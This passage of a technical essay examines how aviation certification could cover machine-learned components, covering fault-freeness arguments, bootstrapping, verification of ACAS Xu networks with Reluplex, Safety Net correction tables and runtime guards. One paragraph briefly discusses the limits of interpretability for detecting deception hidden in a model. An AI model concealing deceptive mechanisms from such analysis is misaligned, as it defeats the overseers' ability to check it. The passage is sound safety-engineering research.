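The regulation's wording leads to a more useful question, which is whether the failure will occur in the life of the aircraft type. Now the formula is

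P(no failure in n hours) = p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)

where λ is the failure rate if there is a fault. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. An engineer who is 90% sure that the software is perfect can therefore be at least 90% sure that it will never fail, over any number of hours. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, think this could by itself satisfy the requirement that nobody anticipates a catastrophe. They doubt that people would accept it, though, if the other 10% might be a system that fails on one flight in 100. Rushby adds that if a regulator approves ten aircraft types with 90% confidence in each, one of them probably has a fault.

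### From n clean hours to 10n more

Testing can remove much of that remaining worry, because a system that fails often is unlikely to pass. But engineers rarely have good grounds for saying how often a faulty system would fail. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference, in which the engineer states only p and the calculation uses the failure rate that gives the worst prediction.

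Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system is perfect, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. The table shows the risk in the next 100,000 hours for several possible failure rates.

| Failure rate if there is a fault | Chance of a fault after the clean test | Chance of failure in the next 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 1.9% | 1.9% |
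| 1 in 41,000 hours | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 5.0% | 0.5% |

A system that fails once in 1,000 hours would almost certainly have failed during the test. One that fails once in a million hours could easily have passed, but it will probably also get through the next 100,000 hours. The worst case is a system that fails about once in 41,000 hours, and even then the chance of failure is only 3.6%.

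The same calculation works for a test of any length. If x = e^(−λn) is the chance that a faulty system survives n hours, the chance of another 10n hours without failure is

(p + (1 − p)x¹¹) / (p + (1 − p)x)

With p at 0.95, the chance that n clean hours will be followed by another 10n never falls below about 96.4%, whatever λ is. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise this as a rule that n clean hours make another 10n likely. An observer with no prior opinion would put the chance at one in eleven.

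Most of this confidence comes from the engineers' belief before the test. They were already 95% sure that the system would never fail, so the test raised the figure by little more than one percentage point. It mainly ruled out the possibility that the system fails very often. If they had started with 50% confidence in perfection, the guaranteed figure for another 10n hours would be only about 60%.

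Like ordinary testing, the rule assumes that the test has no failures, that its conditions match those in service, and that the system does not change. The calculation treats each hour as independent, which is a reasonable approximation when failures are rare. A fault that adds almost nothing to the risk over the period in question would change the result very little, so the system does not have to be literally perfect.

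### Where the 95% comes from

An engineer could use earlier products developed by the same method to predict whether a new one will succeed. If all n earlier products succeeded and the engineer started with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a 95% chance would take 18 successes. Each success would have to be a similar system known to meet the extreme reliability target, and a system that never failed may still have had faults. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought such arguments could support only modest claims. They did not think proofs solved the problem either, because a proof may start from a wrong description of the system or its surroundings.

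Experience since then gives more reason for confidence in how requirements are turned into code than in the requirements themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the software-related failures to the requirements, as with the 737 MAX. 95% confidence that the code meets its requirements may therefore be reasonable, but the calculation also needs confidence in the requirements. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

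### Bootstrapping over the life of a fleet

If the manufacturer can test for only 10,000 hours, a multiplier of ten still falls far short of a billion. But a new aircraft type does not fly a billion hours in its first year, so engineers can use a method called bootstrapping. They seek confidence for a short period with a few aircraft, then use that period's record to justify the next.

If engineers start out 95% confident that a system is perfect, 10,000 hours of testing without failure support 100,000 hours of service. If those also pass without failure, the fleet has 110,000 failure-free hours, enough to support another 1.1 million. After five such stages, the total exceeds a billion hours. The chance of a failure at any point cannot exceed 5%, the engineers' original doubt that the system was perfect. The worst-case risk at each stage is 3.6%, but the five risks do not add up to 18% because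 no single failure rate is the worst case at every stage.

This confidence covers a shorter period when the fleet is growing. If a factory delivers aircraft at a steady rate, the total hours flown grow with the square of the time. The total therefore reaches 11 times its first-year value after √11, or about 3.3, years, so one year without a failure supports confidence for another 2.3 years, not ten. In an example from Bishop and colleagues with a multiplier of five, quadrupling production after five years cuts the period covered from 7.2 years to 4.5. A manufacturer can use such calculations to decide how fast to expand.

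Changing the system or its surroundings weakens the evidence from earlier operation, though some of it may still count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to conditions with fewer difficult situations. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in its safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to only 89.9%, and more of them would add little.

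A single failure invalidates this reasoning, since it proves that the system was not perfect. Repairing the fault does not automatically restore the earlier confidence, because the repair may introduce another fault. Aviation has some protection, since no single failure is supposed to be catastrophic and airlines report smaller incidents that may reveal a fault before it causes an accident. Rushby cites a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying before the repairs are made and some repairs are imperfect.

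#### The risk to early users

In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes the public to undue risk when companies release self-driving cars in phases on the strength of accident-free miles. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified confidence in the design, but in the talk Koopman also criticises arguments that a system is "probably perfect". Koopman would prefer to expand operation as the safety case grows stronger.

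Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face a higher estimated risk. They consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable at every stage, as under ALARP, and failure-free operation keeps lowering the estimate.

The reply is stronger for the fleet than for the individual passenger. In the example, the worst-case risk in the first 100,000 hours is 3.6%, which averages about one failure in 2.8 million hours, or about 360 times the one-in-a-billion limit. The next stage spreads the same 3.6% over 1.1 million hours, so the hourly risk is eleven times lower. Few people fly in the first stage, so the expected number of accidents is small, but each early passenger accepts a risk bound that a regulator would reject for a mature fleet. These are worst-case bounds, and if the engineers' belief is correct, early passengers face no risk from this source. Whether bootstrapping is fair to them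 therefore depends on how well grounded that belief is and whether anyone has told them about the possible risk.

### How exclusion supports a small probability

For a design fault, then, engineers have to examine the design, come to believe that the fault is absent, and derive the low probability of failure from that belief. They cannot establish a tiny failure rate first and conclude from it that the hazard is effectively absent. A claim that software has a one-in-a-billion probability of failure is therefore a claim that the fault is absent, made with some doubt. Developers of a trained network lack the usual grounds for making that claim.

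The same reasoning can strengthen the safety case for a system with a backup. Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 demands, and engineers are 99% confident that a separate backup has no faults. Both can fail together only if the main system fails and the backup has a fault, so the estimated probability of both failing is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per demand. This multiplication is sound as long as the engineers' doubts about the backup are unrelated to their estimate for the main system, because whether the backup has a fault does not change from one input to the next. Multiplying two failure rates would be unsafe, because a difficult input may make both systems fail at once. The engineers still need good grounds for their 99% confidence, which are much easier to find if the backup is simple enough to understand completely.

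## Why trained models do not fit this approach

Engineers trust a conventional program largely because people wrote it from stated requirements and checked the result. In a learned component, a computer instead searches for weights that give a low average error.

### Training by average loss

The usual name for this is empirical risk minimisation. The developers collect m examples, each with an input x, such as an image, and the right answer y. A loss function L measures how far the network's answer h(x) is from y. Training then searches for the function h with the lowest average loss over the examples:

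R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Developers want the network to have a low average error over all the inputs it will meet in service. If the examples are a random sample of those inputs, the average error on the examples gets closer to the average error in service as the number of examples, m, grows. With few examples, a very flexible function can fit them all and still do badly on new ones, so developers also limit how complicated the function can become.

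*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) argued that this is not enough when mistakes can do serious harm. Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty, and an average over examples measures only the risk. The omission hardly matters for a website choosing which news story to show, since its mistakes do little harm and it can learn from billions of clicks, but it matters a great deal for a doctor who uses a model to diagnose a handful of patients. Varshney and Alemzadeh extended the argument to machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars.

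One problem is that a low average error can hide failures on rare inputs. Suppose a million training images of runways include 100 with the sun low behind the runway. Network A gets those 100 wrong and all the others right. Network B gets those 100 right but misses 150 scattered ordinary images. Training would select A because its average error is lower. But A would fail on every approach into a low sun, while B's mistakes would usually last for a single image. Where examples are scarce, a network's confidence scores mean little, and its answers, as Varshney points out, depend mostly on the kind of function its developers chose.

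Conditions in service may also differ from those in the examples, a problem known as distribution shift. Developers can correct for a difference they know about, but they may have no way to find out what the real distribution is.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) tested how quickly performance falls when conditions change. Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening and covering parts of them, and ran five image classifiers on them without retraining the classifiers. Accuracy often fell gradually. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, did more harm than one large patch covering the same area. Lohn also cites results for a speech recogniser that got 5.2% of words wrong on clearly read recordings, slightly better than people did. In real background noise its error rate was 21.6%, against 11.8% for people. These systems are old, but the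 results show why an error rate measured in one set of conditions is poor evidence of the error rate in another.

The loss function also does not measure harm. A ten-pixel error in locating a runway might produce the same loss five miles out as just before touchdown, although only the later error is likely to cause a crash. Developers can give some errors more weight, but Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes of a typical physical system, let alone quantify the harm from each.

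Finally, an average error rate can understate a passenger's risk on a particular flight. Network A's rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, understates the risk on an approach into a low sun. Hidden failures in aircraft systems pose a similar problem, since an acceptable average can conceal a few very dangerous flights.

Someone who favours risk minimisation could accept all of this and change the calculation. Developers could collect more low-sun images. They could also choose the network with the lowest average error under the worst of a range of possible conditions, which Varshney compares to using an engineer's safety factor. If low-sun images might make up as much as 1% of those seen in service, network A's worst average error is 1% and B's is about 0.015%, so developers using this method would choose B. However, the method only works for conditions that somebody has thought of. Varshney's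 argument shows that a low average loss is not enough evidence of safety, but it does not show that training can never produce a safe component.

### Requirements, specifications and understanding

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why a neural network that finds runways lacks the traceability that DO-178C requires. The network has millions of weights, and no requirement specifies the value of any one of them. The weights come from data, so developers would have to trace requirements to the data instead. They can link "find runways at dusk" to a set of images taken at dusk, but those images are only examples of what the requirement covers. The program that runs the network is easier to trace because developers can write and check it in the conventional way.

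Developers also have no complete specification of what a runway looks like. They can specify the output precisely, for instance by requiring the network to place each corner of the runway within a certain number of pixels, but they cannot write down which of all possible images contain a runway, and where. If they could, they would have little need for machine learning. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a trained model as correct if it matches the true function for every input, and adds that the true function is usually unknown. In practice, developers rely on people to label images. Durand and colleagues gave outside annotators precise instructions and checked a random sample of their work. If the instructions omit runways that are partly under snow, the requirement has a gap that comparing the model's output with the labels will not reveal.

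Aviation's approach to software also depends on engineers understanding the design well enough to believe that it contains no faults. If a runway finder gets 20 of 10,000 test images wrong, they know it makes mistakes. They could still claim, perhaps correctly, that it never misses a runway for long enough to endanger a landing. But they could not confirm this by reading the weights, and they have no record of earlier networks known to meet such a requirement. Without grounds for believing the claim, they are in the same position as the observer who, after n hours without failure, puts the chance of another 10n failure-free hours at only one in eleven.

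Conventional software is not always well understood either. *Understanding* (2026) cites a group of American government agencies that identified a "software understanding gap", which arose because investment in producing software had outstripped investment in understanding it for decades. The paper also warns that collecting evidence is not the same as understanding. Still, an engineer who doubts a page of conventional code can usually read it and find out what it does.

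### Errors that share a cause

Lohn calculated that a classifier handling ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to make only one mistake in 1,000 hours, which is roughly aviation's limit for minor failures. The best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one image in 100. But a landing system could be designed to fail only if the network misses the runway several times in a row, which ought to be much rarer than a single miss.

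How much rarer depends on why the network misses. Suppose it misses 1 image in 1,000, and the system fails after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability for any three consecutive images is

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in 1 billion

However, consecutive images from a camera are very similar, and a frozen network tends to give similar answers to similar images. Suppose that 99% of the misses are isolated, but 1% come from a lasting cause such as low sun, which spoils all three images. The probability is now about

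1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

This is 10,000 times higher, although the network's error rate is the same. Waiting for ten misses in a row would not help, because low sun would cause ten in a row about as often as it causes three, even though ten independent misses would practically never happen.

Testers can easily overlook such a cause. If each spell of low sun spoils 100 images, a million images from continuous flights contain 0.1 spells on average, so about 90% of test sets that size contain none. With one of those sets, testers would measure a miss rate of almost exactly 1 in 1,000 and see no long runs of misses.

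If engineers know the common cause, they can split the data by it and estimate a failure rate for each part, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends. A test made up entirely of approaches into low sun would expose the problem quickly. Engineers can also make independence more plausible by using different kinds of sensor and training the networks on separate data. For causes nobody has identified, they have to estimate how strongly failures depend on each other, and rare failures provide little data for that.

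Shared causes make errors correlated, which hurts a design that relies on one step to cover for another but slightly helps one that needs both to be right. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives figures for two steps of an AI security system, each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both steps would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. With the measured correlation, the figure is 1.67%, or 6.7 times as high, but the chance that at least one step is wrong falls from 9.75% to 8.33%.

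### From a safety target to an error rate

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, starts from a safety target and calculates the allowable error rate for a network. The example is a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Pilots also look out for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. Under the safety assessment, the learned component may miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

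The component has 12 images in which to find a sign, and it reports one if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, added up from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. When p is 0.1, the result is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of what the assessment allows. The component reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss at most one image in ten, and calculates that developers need 26,393 independent images to estimate its error rate to within 0.012. Both requirements are well within reach.

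The weak point is the assumption of independence, which Pai acknowledges successive images do not satisfy. Pai responds that the formula only sets the requirement, and that developers must then verify the component with realistic, correlated images. The argument therefore depends mostly on that verification. If just 1% of the misses lasted through all 12 images, the component would miss about 1 sign in 1,000, five times the limit. If every miss lasted that long, it would miss one sign in ten. A network can therefore meet the requirement for single images while the system falls far short of its target.

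Testing whole taxi operations avoids the assumption that images are independent. About 15,000 representative operations without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the component meets the limit of 2 in 10,000. That is a large number of tests but a possible one, unlike the billions of hours needed to test against the limit for catastrophic failures.

Durand and colleagues at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, faced a somewhat stricter target. Their network finds the runway during landing, and their safety assessment allowed it to fail on 1 approach in 10,000. They had 3,488 real images for the final test, but these came from only nine flights, so the images gave far less independent evidence than their number suggests. They estimated the failure rate using simulated approaches. An algorithm chose combinations of distance and descent angle, located the boundary between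 success and failure, and weighted the failures by how often such conditions are expected to occur in service.

The estimate was 5.8 failures in 1,000 approaches, 58 times the limit. The researchers had stopped the algorithm early to show what a developer might do next. One option was to switch the network on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they expected it to stay within the limit. This keeps the same network but excludes the conditions in which it does badly. Any such estimate also depends on the simulator and on the conditions the developers chose to vary. The researchers varied only two conditions here, so low sun could not have affected the result.

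### A statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a procedure that could apply to many kinds of AI system. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. Statistical tools then estimate whether the system meets the limit. These tools only require running the network, so a regulator would not need access to its weights. Because the authority must state a number, the developer cannot quietly decide how much risk the public should accept.

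The basic tool, RoMA, makes many randomly disturbed copies of one image and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause a mistake. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

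On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test with typing errors in text, it estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

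Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic braking system for cars, has a target of one failure in a billion hours. They present it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. Their margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any bounded quantity but gives very cautious margins. With a million images and 99% confidence, the margin is about 1 in 660. Shrinking it to one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion billion images, or some 73,000 years at a million images a second. If the test simply counted failures and found none, it would need only about 4.6 billion images. A computer could process that many, but nobody is likely to collect that many independent, representative scenes.

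The bell curve is another difficulty, because an event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, far beyond most of the data. Two curves can fit the data equally well and differ enormously at that distance, as with the strength of the airship's cables. The averages also include only images that the network classified correctly before anyone disturbed them, so they leave out any pedestrian it failed to recognise in the original image.

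Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate does not cover conditions outside the chosen range. Their method could give useful evidence about fairly common failures under known disturbances. On present evidence, neither their method nor Pai's can show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. Even if one could, it would establish a low failure rate without giving any reason to think the fault was absent.

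### Interpretability as a form of exclusion

Varshney proposed supplying such a reason by making sure people can understand how a model reaches its answers, so that they can find and remove the parts that depend on accidents of the training data. Varshney considered this a form of inherently safe design, along with leaving out any variable that does not help cause the outcome.

This can work for a small model with a few named variables. If a model that predicts engine wear relies on the name of the mechanic who filled in the form, an engineer can delete that variable, and the model can no longer depend on it directly. This is much harder with images, because the same pixels may show a runway in one image and a hangar in the next. Varshney accepts that simpler models may be less accurate under normal conditions, much as an airship loses some lift by using helium instead of hydrogen. Durand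 and colleagues reject a restriction to interpretable models because they think it would sacrifice the safety improvements of more powerful networks.

The alternative is to train a powerful network and work out afterwards what it does. Varshney and Alemzadeh argued that this could not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that the network actually uses. Researchers have since developed mechanistic interpretability to try to find the actual rule by reconstructing a network's internal calculations, but they cannot yet use it to exclude hazards in networks of practical size.

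The closest work to this approach used very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks to pick the largest number in a short list, then used their understanding of the calculation to prove a lower limit on accuracy. Across 102 proof strategies, they found that better understanding led to shorter proofs and tighter limits. The main obstacle to going further was that small errors accumulated with no pattern that a proof could exploit.

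Researchers usually study larger networks through a simpler stand-in network, trained to imitate part of the original. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how this can mislead. The stand-in has features, which are internal signals with labels people can understand. In one example, the most active features indicated that a sentence was about growing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording with the same meaning, they indicated workplace culture. With one type of stand-in for GPT-2, an old language model, rewording a sentence could replace about 18 of the 20 most active features.

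Ladner and Althoff also found a way to prove how far a stand-in can depart from the original within a given range of inputs, and training with this limit in mind lowered it by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee stability for only two or three of the top 20 features. Some of the instability probably comes from the original model, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the smallest rewordings. In that case, the explanation may be right, and the model itself is unreliable.

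Failing to find a dangerous mechanism is also weak evidence that none exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's calculations and finds no sign of deception, even though there could be deception in the other 70%. It also describes a case in which one team explained how small networks solve a certain algebra problem, a second team found that explanation incomplete, and a third found both teams' explanations incomplete. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one layer of protection among several, not a guarantee by itself.

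Other recent work makes narrower claims. *Certified Circuits* (2026) can prove that an explanation stays the same after limited changes to the data used to find it, but a stable explanation may describe an unsafe network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests finding the components that cause a network to fail a robustness check, so that developers can repair them. *Explainable AI* (2026) only proposes that explanations tested against physical laws could become a path to certification.

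The work closest to aircraft certification is *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which tests conditions that a network must satisfy if it relies on sound principles rather than coincidences in the training images. If such a test revealed that a network located runways by detecting nearby hangars, engineers would have good reason to reject it, even if its error rate was excellent. A pass would make them more confident that the network did not make that mistake, but they would still not know how well it works when the sun is low.

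## Proving, checking and guarding a learned component

Some learned components take only a few numbers as input, and engineers already have the right answer for a large set of cases, whereas nobody can specify which of all possible images contain a runway. Engineers can prove that these components have a particular property, or check their answers one by one. Where they can do neither, they can surround the component with simpler systems that limit the harm it can do.

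### The ACAS X table

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. It often raises false alarms, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Its planned replacement is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). One version, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advice to crewed aircraft, and another, ACAS Xu, can also tell a drone to turn.

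Nobody wrote the rules of ACAS X by hand. The designers described an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the situation changes from moment to moment, partly by chance and partly because of the chosen manoeuvre. A computer then calculates a score Q for each manoeuvre a in each situation s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, which is negative for a collision or an alert. P is the probability that the next situation will be s′, and the sum covers all possible next situations. The last term is the score of the best manoeuvre available in s′. The computer works backwards from the end of the encounter and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the situation and picks the manoeuvre with the highest score.

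As an invented example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an instruction to turn carries a penalty of 1. If flying on has a one-in-20,000 chance of collision and turning removes it, the average penalty for flying on is 0.5 points, so it is better not to turn. If the chance is one in 5,000, the average penalty is 2 points, and turning is better. The table is therefore a product of risk minimisation, and allows a small chance of collision to avoid disruptive alerts.

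*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table for horizontal manoeuvres. Seven numbers define each situation, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. For each situation, the table scores the five things the system can advise, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries, mainly where neighbouring scores were similar, made it 180 times smaller but still left 120 million situations. With five scores per situation and four bytes per score, the smaller table takes up about 2.4 gigabytes. Modern hardware can easily hold that, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and the table would have to shrink to about 120 megabytes to run on existing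 ones.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores in only 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the space. Training it to minimise the average squared error worked poorly, because the two best options often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can reverse their order. Where the table's best option was a turn, the network chose the same option only 72–74% of the time. The researchers then increased the penalty for errors that made the best option look worse or another option look better, and agreement rose to 90–94%.

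In millions of simulated encounters, their network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. It smoothed out some abrupt changes that come from storing a continuous problem on a grid. So a network can differ from the table without being more dangerous. But a good average doesn't rule out a rare and lethal mistake, such as a turn towards the other aircraft.

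### Proving properties with Reluplex

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented a tool that can prove a network never makes a particular kind of mistake. An engineer might want to show, for example, that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex turns the network into a set of equations, adds the opposite of the desired property, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any input it finds is a concrete example of the mistake. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those between the points of the grid.

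Proofs about the network are difficult because most of its units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on such proofs.

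Reluplex lets a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, repairs the disagreements as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Splitting is often unnecessary, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the method to a type of network commonly used for images.

Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could, and its developers used it to prove that early ACAS Xu networks had properties from a list of ten. Each proof excluded one kind of mistake for every input in a stated region, but it did not cover other mistakes or other regions. The effort required could still grow exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found that no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

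### Checking every grid point

For collision avoidance, the table already contains the right answer at every grid point, so nobody has to estimate an error rate from a sample. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, run the network on every grid point and record the points where its answer differs from the table's. These points and their correct answers form a smaller table of corrections. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point and uses the correction for that point if there is one, or the network's answer if there isn't. The researchers call this combination a Safety Net.

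Developers usually hold back some examples to test whether a network works on new ones. Here the set already contained every possible example, so the researchers used all of it for both training and testing. They wanted the networks to memorise the examples, which is normally a fault.

They built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. HCAS gives horizontal advice using 40 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are closest. VCAS gives vertical advice using nine networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice. The sizes below are in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5% larger than megabytes.

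| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that ACAS X would need as a pure table. On that basis, the Safety Nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller, and both would fit in the memory of a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes.

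The comparison is uneven because HCAS and VCAS cover a much smaller problem than ACAS X, and their Safety Nets store only the best option at each point, without the scores. A plain list of the best options on the same grids, at one byte per point, would need about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. That is smaller than either Safety Net and involves no neural network.

Much of the VCAS total comes from storing corrections inefficiently, at about 280 bytes each. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list but more than half its size. HCAS also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A comparable grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion points in each part, against 53,792 in each part of HCAS. Christensen and colleagues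 caution that a production version would be considerably larger than theirs. They have shown that the method works, but not yet that it saves space on the real system.

They tried networks with two to seven hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output, and 25 to 200 units in each, training every design five times. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, and wider networks mainly gave less consistent results. Plain ReLUs outperformed two newer kinds of unit that often do better on other tasks, probably because the table's advice switches abruptly between options. Training the networks to pick the best option instead of reproducing every score also helped, and in small networks it reduced the typical number of corrections at least tenfold. The final HCAS networks have three layers of 100 units and the VCAS networks have five. An ordinary processor computes an answer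 in less than 50 millionths of a second, and ACAS X updates its advice only about once a second.

None of these choices affects the correctness of the answers at the grid points. A worse network only needs more corrections, and if it were wrong everywhere, the corrections would make up the whole table. A Safety Net therefore passes the test for exclusion, in which we assume that the triggering event is certain. However often the network is wrong, the system always matches the table at the grid points, provided that the stored corrections are intact and the lookup software works. Engineers can check both assumptions by conventional methods.

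### What a Safety Net leaves open

Excluding departures from the table is a much weaker guarantee than excluding collisions. The designers computed the table by minimising an expected cost, so it contains any mistakes they made about costs and probabilities. If they underestimated how sharply other aircraft turn, the Safety Net will reproduce the resulting errors exactly. Christensen and colleagues also assume that both aircraft broadcast their positions and that pilots first judge whether they can safely follow the advice.

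Aircraft are also rarely exactly at a grid point. Directions in the HCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the other aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is nearly 800 feet to one side. Distances are 25 feet apart at close range but 8,000 feet apart at the far edge. The right advice for the grid point may be wrong for the real position, and checking every grid point cannot detect this error. The original table also has gaps between points, and accounts differ on how it handles them. Julian and colleagues say it rounds to the nearest point, while Christensen and colleagues say it blends the scores of neighbouring points.

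An earlier Safety Net, described by Mathieu Damour and colleagues in 2021, covered the gaps by dividing the inputs into boxes. For each box, they tried to prove that every answer the network could give was consistent with the table. They used a fast approximate method first, then tried Reluplex and a similar tool on the boxes it left undecided. They added any box without a proof to the table of corrections. But they studied only one pair of speeds at a single time to closest approach, which already produced 304,000 boxes. Their best networks also took up at least 122 megabytes.

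Sensor errors need a separate argument. ACAS Xu allows for them by considering several positions where the other aircraft might be, giving each a weight, and choosing the option with the best weighted average score. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft is at X and a 40% chance that it is at Y. A left turn scores 10 at X and 0 at Y, and a right turn scores 9 at both. The average is 6 for left and 9 for right, so the system should turn right. A Safety Net that stores only the best option for each position has left for X and right for Y. If it chooses the option with the most weight, it turns left. Storing the scores would solve this, but engineers would then have to verify the scores as well as the choices.

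The method also requires a complete list of inputs and their correct answers, so it can't be used for most systems that rely on a camera. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

### How a runtime guard works

When engineers cannot check a component's answers in advance, they can add a runtime guard, a separate mechanism that checks each answer as it appears and blocks or overrides it when necessary. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to an established aviation design in which a simple monitor watches a complicated function. Engineers typically develop the monitor to level A and the function to level C. The monitor can switch to a backup, which may be a cruder system that only has to keep the aircraft safe.

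Suppose a small drone with fixed wings has a learned autopilot. The wings produce lift only if they meet the oncoming air at a moderate angle. If the angle becomes too steep, most of the lift disappears and the drone stalls. For this drone, that happens at 15 degrees. A guard can stop the autopilot from commanding a stall in five steps:

1. Sensors measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.
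2. The guard subtracts this angle from 15 degrees to get the stall margin.
3. When the autopilot issues a command, the guard calculates how much of the margin it would use up.
4. If enough margin would remain, the guard passes on the command.
5. If not, the guard substitutes the steepest command that leaves enough margin, or hands over to a simple backup that lowers the nose.

The margin has to cover everything that can go wrong before the guard takes effect. If the sensors may be off by 1 degree, the autopilot can raise the angle by 10 degrees per second, and the guard needs 0.15 seconds to measure and react, then

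required margin = 1 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.5 degrees

The guard must therefore keep the measured angle below 12.5 degrees. At an airspeed of 25 metres per second, a sudden upward gust of 3 metres per second adds about 7 degrees, so allowing for such a gust lowers the limit to below 6 degrees.

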